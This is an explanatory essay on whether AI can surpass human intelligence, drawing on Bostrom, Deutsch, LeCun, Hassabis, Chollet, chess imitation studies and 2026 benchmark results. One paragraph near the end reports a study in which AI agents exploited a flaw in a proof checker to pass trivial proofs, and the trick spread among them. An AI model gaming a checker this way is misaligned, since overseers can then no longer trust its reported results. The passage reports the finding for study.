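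The first two rows follow from the formula for bounded optimality. If people already run nearly the best program for their brains, only a different machine can do much better. If they run a poor one, better hardware running an equally poor program may do little better. In the invented table, the large machine added 2 points with the poor method and 40 with the good one. The third row holds because a machine that copies people also copies the gaps in what they know. The fourth holds because missing information lowers even the ideal agent's score.

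All four can be true at once, for different tasks or even for the same one. Suppose, as an extreme case, that only the lowest limit matters, and that the brain allows a score of 40, inherited knowledge 45 and the problem 100. People then score 40, and a machine with unlimited hardware and the same knowledge scores 45. The remaining 55 points depend on finding new knowledge. So even if machines pass people for the first reason, they may not pass them by much.

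### Faster, more numerous or better minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass people. A *speed superintelligence* does what a person can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many minds that together far outperform any existing group. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than chimpanzees. Better hardware and copying could produce the first two without better methods.

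Bostrom points out that a mind running a million times faster than a brain could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The speedup applies only to thinking, however. If a medical project needs six years of thought and four years of trials with patients, the faster mind finishes the thinking in about three minutes but still has to wait four years for the trials. The project then takes about four years instead of ten, which is only 2.5 times faster.

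Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power. Digital minds can take in and produce information faster, think faster, and keep far more in working memory. They can move to better hardware and make exact copies of themselves, including everything they have learned. They can also share experience directly. For example, copies that learn from different data can average the changes to their weights, so that each benefits from all the data.

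These advantages correspond closely to human limits. People can hold only a few chunks of information in mind at once, act at about 10 bits per second, and have to teach each child from the beginning. Genewein and colleagues therefore think artificial intelligence is unlikely to level off near human level, at least if groups of AI systems count. They leave open whether a single system might.

If single systems did stall, their numbers could still grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on it 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times:

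$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 \approx 11$$

They round this down to tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, so for every copy of a system running today, ten billion could run, which is more than the number of people alive. They call this an extrapolation and expect that growth could slow well before then.

More researchers do not produce proportionally more discoveries. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and others that keeping computer chips improving at their old rate takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, a workforce of machines could grow to 18 times its size in about 15 months. But copies of one system, unlike 18 different researchers, have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question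 how much near-identical systems gain from working together.

Another objection is that human intelligence is already collective. Burke and Wills starved because they lacked a procedure that other people knew, and Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have found general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive. On this view, a machine that beats individual people has not yet passed human intelligence. Genewein and colleagues accept this higher standard. They roughly define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

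The objection raises the standard machines must meet, but it doesn't show that they will fail to meet it. Machines can learn from the same books as people, and once one copy has learned something, the others can know it without years of schooling.

### Whether people can understand everything

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that there can be no quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A computer with enough memory can run any program that any other computer can run. If minds are programs, no mind can follow a line of reasoning that others cannot. Deutsch concludes that people can understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory, and that technology can give them more of both.

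Deutsch's argument holds for carrying out steps, but understanding may take more. Suppose a network needs $10^{15}$ operations to predict the shape of a protein. A person doing one operation per second with pen and paper would need 32 million years. They would get the right shape but might still not understand why it was right. Deutsch can reply that they could look for a shorter explanation, but nobody has shown that every useful prediction has one short enough to work through in a human lifetime.

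Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued over a similar question in December 2025. According to The Deep View's *Demis vs. LeCun*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing" as general intelligence, because even people don't have it. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reports. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but he considers both brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines, which in theory can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

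LeCun answered that he objects to the use of "general" to mean "human-level", according to Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*. He supported this with a calculation about the optic nerve. Treat its million fibres as switches that are either on or off, which gives $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible patterns. A visual task might require a yes or a no for each pattern, so there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ possible tasks. If the brain's $10^{14}$ synapses store 32 bits each, the share of these tasks that it could be set up to perform is at most

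$$\frac{2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}}{2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}}$$

which is practically zero.

The calculation is correct, but it applies equally to any machine. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe could be in $2^{10^{80}}$ states. Because $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ is about $10^{301{,}030}$, it too could perform almost none of the tasks. LeCun has therefore shown that every finite mind is specialised, but not that people are more specialised than machines could be.

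Nearly all of these tasks are also arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern to learn. Discussing what an ordinary computer can model, Hassabis says in an interview (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that most things in nature have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time. A mind that can find such structure doesn't need to be able to do the arbitrary tasks.

Deutsch and Hassabis make claims about minds with as much time and memory as they need, while LeCun's point is about minds with a fixed amount. LeCun's case matters more for the ceiling of real systems, because their time and memory are limited. Even if two minds can run the same programs, one may solve in a second a problem that would take the other longer than its lifetime.

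LeCun and Hassabis agreed more about existing AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called the systems of the day "nowhere near" it. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 came eight months later.

### Chollet's optimum

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, and efficiency can have a maximum. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference, and he thinks people are already close to that point. Machines will have more speed and memory, but in his view people can get most of the benefit of both from notebooks, databases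 and other tools.

Nobody has measured how close people are to the optimum. Even if Chollet is right, a limit on learning efficiency doesn't limit how much a system can learn in total. Suppose a machine learns exactly as much from each hour of experience as a person does. If 1,000 copies of it run for a year and combine what they learn, the machine gains 1,000 years of experience. It would be no more intelligent than a person by Chollet's definition, but it might still be far better at medicine or engineering.

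Towell, a blogger, accepts that people learn efficiently but denies that tools can replace working memory. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still compare only a few at a time. Some patterns appear only when one considers all the variables together, and Towell thinks protein shapes depend on such patterns. People failed for decades to predict these shapes reliably, even with supercomputers, until DeepMind's program AlphaFold succeeded.

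His argument needs a qualification, because a person with a small working memory can still work with patterns that involve many variables, as long as someone knows a procedure that handles them in turn. For example, whether a string of 500 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones depends on every digit, but a person can find out by reading one digit at a time and remembering only "odd" or "even". The difficulty is finding such a procedure, and for proteins people did not find one they could follow without a machine.

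A small memory may also have benefits. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. People can communicate only slowly, so they have to summarise what they know in general concepts, which help them plan and predict. A machine that can exchange vast amounts of data has less need to form such concepts and may never do so. Language models can learn many of them from human text, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

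Chollet had argued earlier that extra intelligence brings little benefit. In an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he wrote that someone with an IQ of 170 is no more likely to have a great impact on their field than someone with an IQ of 130. He noted that many of the most influential scientists scored in the 120s or 130s, and that roughly 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or more.

Those numbers are compatible with a large benefit. About 170 million people have an IQ above 130, over 3,000 times as many as Chollet counts above 170. Suppose that each person in the top group is 100 times as likely to make a great discovery as each of the others. They would still make only about 3% of the discoveries:

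$$\frac{100 \times 50{,}000}{100 \times 50{,}000 + 170{,}000{,}000} \approx 3\%$$

Most great scientists would then have high but unexceptional scores even if intelligence mattered enormously. Differences between people also cover only a small part of the relevant range, since all human brains share the same basic design.

### Better forecasts of the weather

Some limits are the same for every mind. Imagine a mind with a perfect model of the atmosphere and as much computing power as it wants. It still has to start its forecast from measurements, which contain small errors, and in a chaotic system these errors grow. If they double every two days, an initial error $e_0$ becomes

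$$e(t) = e_0 \cdot 2^{t/2}$$

after $t$ days. The forecast is useless once the error reaches some size $E$, which happens after

$$T = 2 \log_2 \frac{E}{e_0}\ \text{days}$$

Measurements 1,000 times finer reduce $e_0$ by a factor of 1,000, which adds $2 \log_2 1000 \approx 20$ days. Another factor of 1,000 adds only another 20. A mind clever enough to build such instruments could predict a few weeks further ahead, but not years.

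Even this may be too optimistic. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the weather double much faster than errors in large ones. Finer measurements would then leave errors only in the smallest features, where they grow very quickly. If the first tenfold improvement added 5 days, the next 2.5, and each later one half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 10 days.

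A mind can sometimes achieve its goals despite limits on what it can forecast. A farmer who can't predict frost can build a greenhouse, and a more intelligent mind might think of better ways to make the weather matter less. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about hard computations. Perfect chess would require a search too long for any computer, but programs can play well enough without it to beat every human. They conclude that we can often learn little about how good a machine can get from a proof that perfection is impossible.

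### Learning from weaker players

Under the third prediction, a machine that learns only by imitating people should end up about as good as they are. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The training data contained only the moves and result of each game as text, with no board or list of the rules.

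One network learned from players rated at most 1,000 and reached a rating of about 1,450. On an Elo scale, a player rated 450 points above an opponent scores about 93 points in 100 games. A second learned from players rated up to 1,300 and reached about 1,500. Both ended up rated higher than everyone they had learned from, although neither had practised against anyone or been rewarded for winning.

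The explanation lies in how a network chooses its moves. Training teaches it the share $p(y)$ of players who would make each move $y$. A setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$, then determines how strongly the network favours the most popular moves:

$$P_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, while 15% play each of four different blunders. At a temperature of 1, the network plays the best move 40% of the time, like the players. At 0.25 it does so 93% of the time, and close to 0 it almost always does. Lowering the temperature in effect takes a vote among the players, which the best move wins because their mistakes are split among the four blunders.

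Zhang and colleagues proved that a network that perfectly imitates an equal mixture of experts cannot beat the best of them unless its temperature is lowered. They also found that most of the improvement from lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. The first network's estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some.

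Voting stops working when most players make the same mistake. Suppose 55% of players fall into a trap and 45% see through it. At a temperature of 1, the network avoids the trap 45% of the time, but at a temperature close to 0, the network falls for it every time and so does worse than the players.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a third network, on players rated up to 1,500, and it did not surpass them. In common positions, the moves in its training games varied less than those in the weaker players' games. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 is like a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't fully explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. A stronger player has ideas that most weaker players lack, and a vote among the weaker players won't produce them. Zhang and colleagues stress that their networks removed errors and did not discover new ways of reasoning.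 DeepMind's comparison of two Go networks fits this, since the network that imitated professionals lost to one that had learned by playing itself.

Imitators can surpass their sources in other ways too. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world. Voting worked well when the experts made independent errors. Although each of the 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts, the network answered over 80% of the questions correctly, because about 20 experts gave the correct answer to each question while the wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities.

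A network can also exploit the fact that people tend to write about what they know. Imagine a lawyer who is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of questions about codes, and a cryptographer for whom the figures are reversed. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, each would score 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a network that copies this text is right in

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$$

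of cases on either subject, even without a lower temperature. It would lose this advantage if both wrote equally often about everything.

The third way is to combine facts that no single person has put together. If one expert knows that an inventor was born in a certain town, and another knows which country the town is in, a network trained on both can work out the inventor's country of birth, which neither expert knew. A network trained on millions of authors could draw a very large number of such conclusions, so an imitator may far surpass any one person before it runs out of facts to combine.

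Still, it needs concepts that someone has already supplied. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the *abstraction barrier*. They imagine a modern language model trained on the same amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. People found these concepts by observing the world and testing their ideas over centuries.

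*Limits to Learning* also compares people with language models. Imitation lets a person quickly learn what others have already worked out, but a person with nothing left to imitate has to go back to trial and error. A machine can also learn by trial and error if it can find out whether an attempt succeeded. AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own games because the rules of Go determine the winner. In mathematics, a program can check a proof written in a formal language. In biology, the machine may have to wait months for the result of an experiment.

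AI systems trained on results from a flawed checker can learn to exploit its flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found an error in the automatic proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents tried to report it. If an engineer had used the approved proofs as training data, the next generation of agents would have learned to cheat the checker instead of proving theorems.

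### The predictions and the results of 2026

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI corrected and shortened the set between those dates, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but corrections can hardly explain such a large difference.

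A single human expert could hardly match that score across so many fields, but mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers. A system that imitated many specialists and combined their knowledge could in principle do as well. The result shows that a machine can outperform any one person, but not that it can go beyond what people collectively know.

New theorems are a better test. Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written in a single batch. Many of the manuscripts contain proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. If the results are correct, machines have gone beyond the answers in their training data. The third prediction allows this in fields such as mathematics,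 where results are easy to check.

This success may partly reflect where people choose to use AI systems. Developers prefer tasks they can score automatically, because they can train models on them, and successes on these tasks are also easier to announce. So the true difference between mathematics and biology could be smaller than it appears from the list.

Other results on the list seem to come more from the speed and number of AI systems than from the quality of their thinking. AI systems translated Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A programmer who translated 200 lines a day would need 2,500 working days, or about ten years. A competent programmer could take each step, so the translation is evidence for what Bostrom calls speed or collective superintelligence, but not for quality superintelligence.

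METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by a *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes successfully half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

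These figures show no plateau up to the point where the test runs out of long tasks, but they can't show whether there is one beyond it. The horizon also measures how well machines do tasks that people can already do, so it would not distinguish a machine that thinks better than people from one that thinks as well as they do but is more persistent.

Faster research would be a more direct sign that machines can raise their own ceiling. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A share of the work is not the same as an increase in speed. If that 26% had taken no time at all and everything else had gone at its old pace, the work as a whole would have gone

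$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast, well short of a doubling. The actual effect could be larger if Claude also sped up the work that people led, or smaller if people had to spend time checking what it did.

These results don't show whether people or machines have the better learning rule, because the machines had far more data than any person. They also don't place machines on a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no such scale exists, and that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman abilities with errors few people would make. Machines may therefore be far ahead of people in one field and behind them in another for years.

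Genewein and colleagues mention a test that Hassabis proposed in 2025 for the ability to form new concepts, which is the hardest ability to explain as imitation. The test is whether an AI system with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could discover general relativity. Hassabis thought that the systems of 2025 could not. To run the test, researchers would have to train a large model on text from before that time and exclude any trace of later physics. The surviving text from that period is much smaller than a modern training set, so if the model failed, they would not know whether it was unable to form new concepts or had too little training data.
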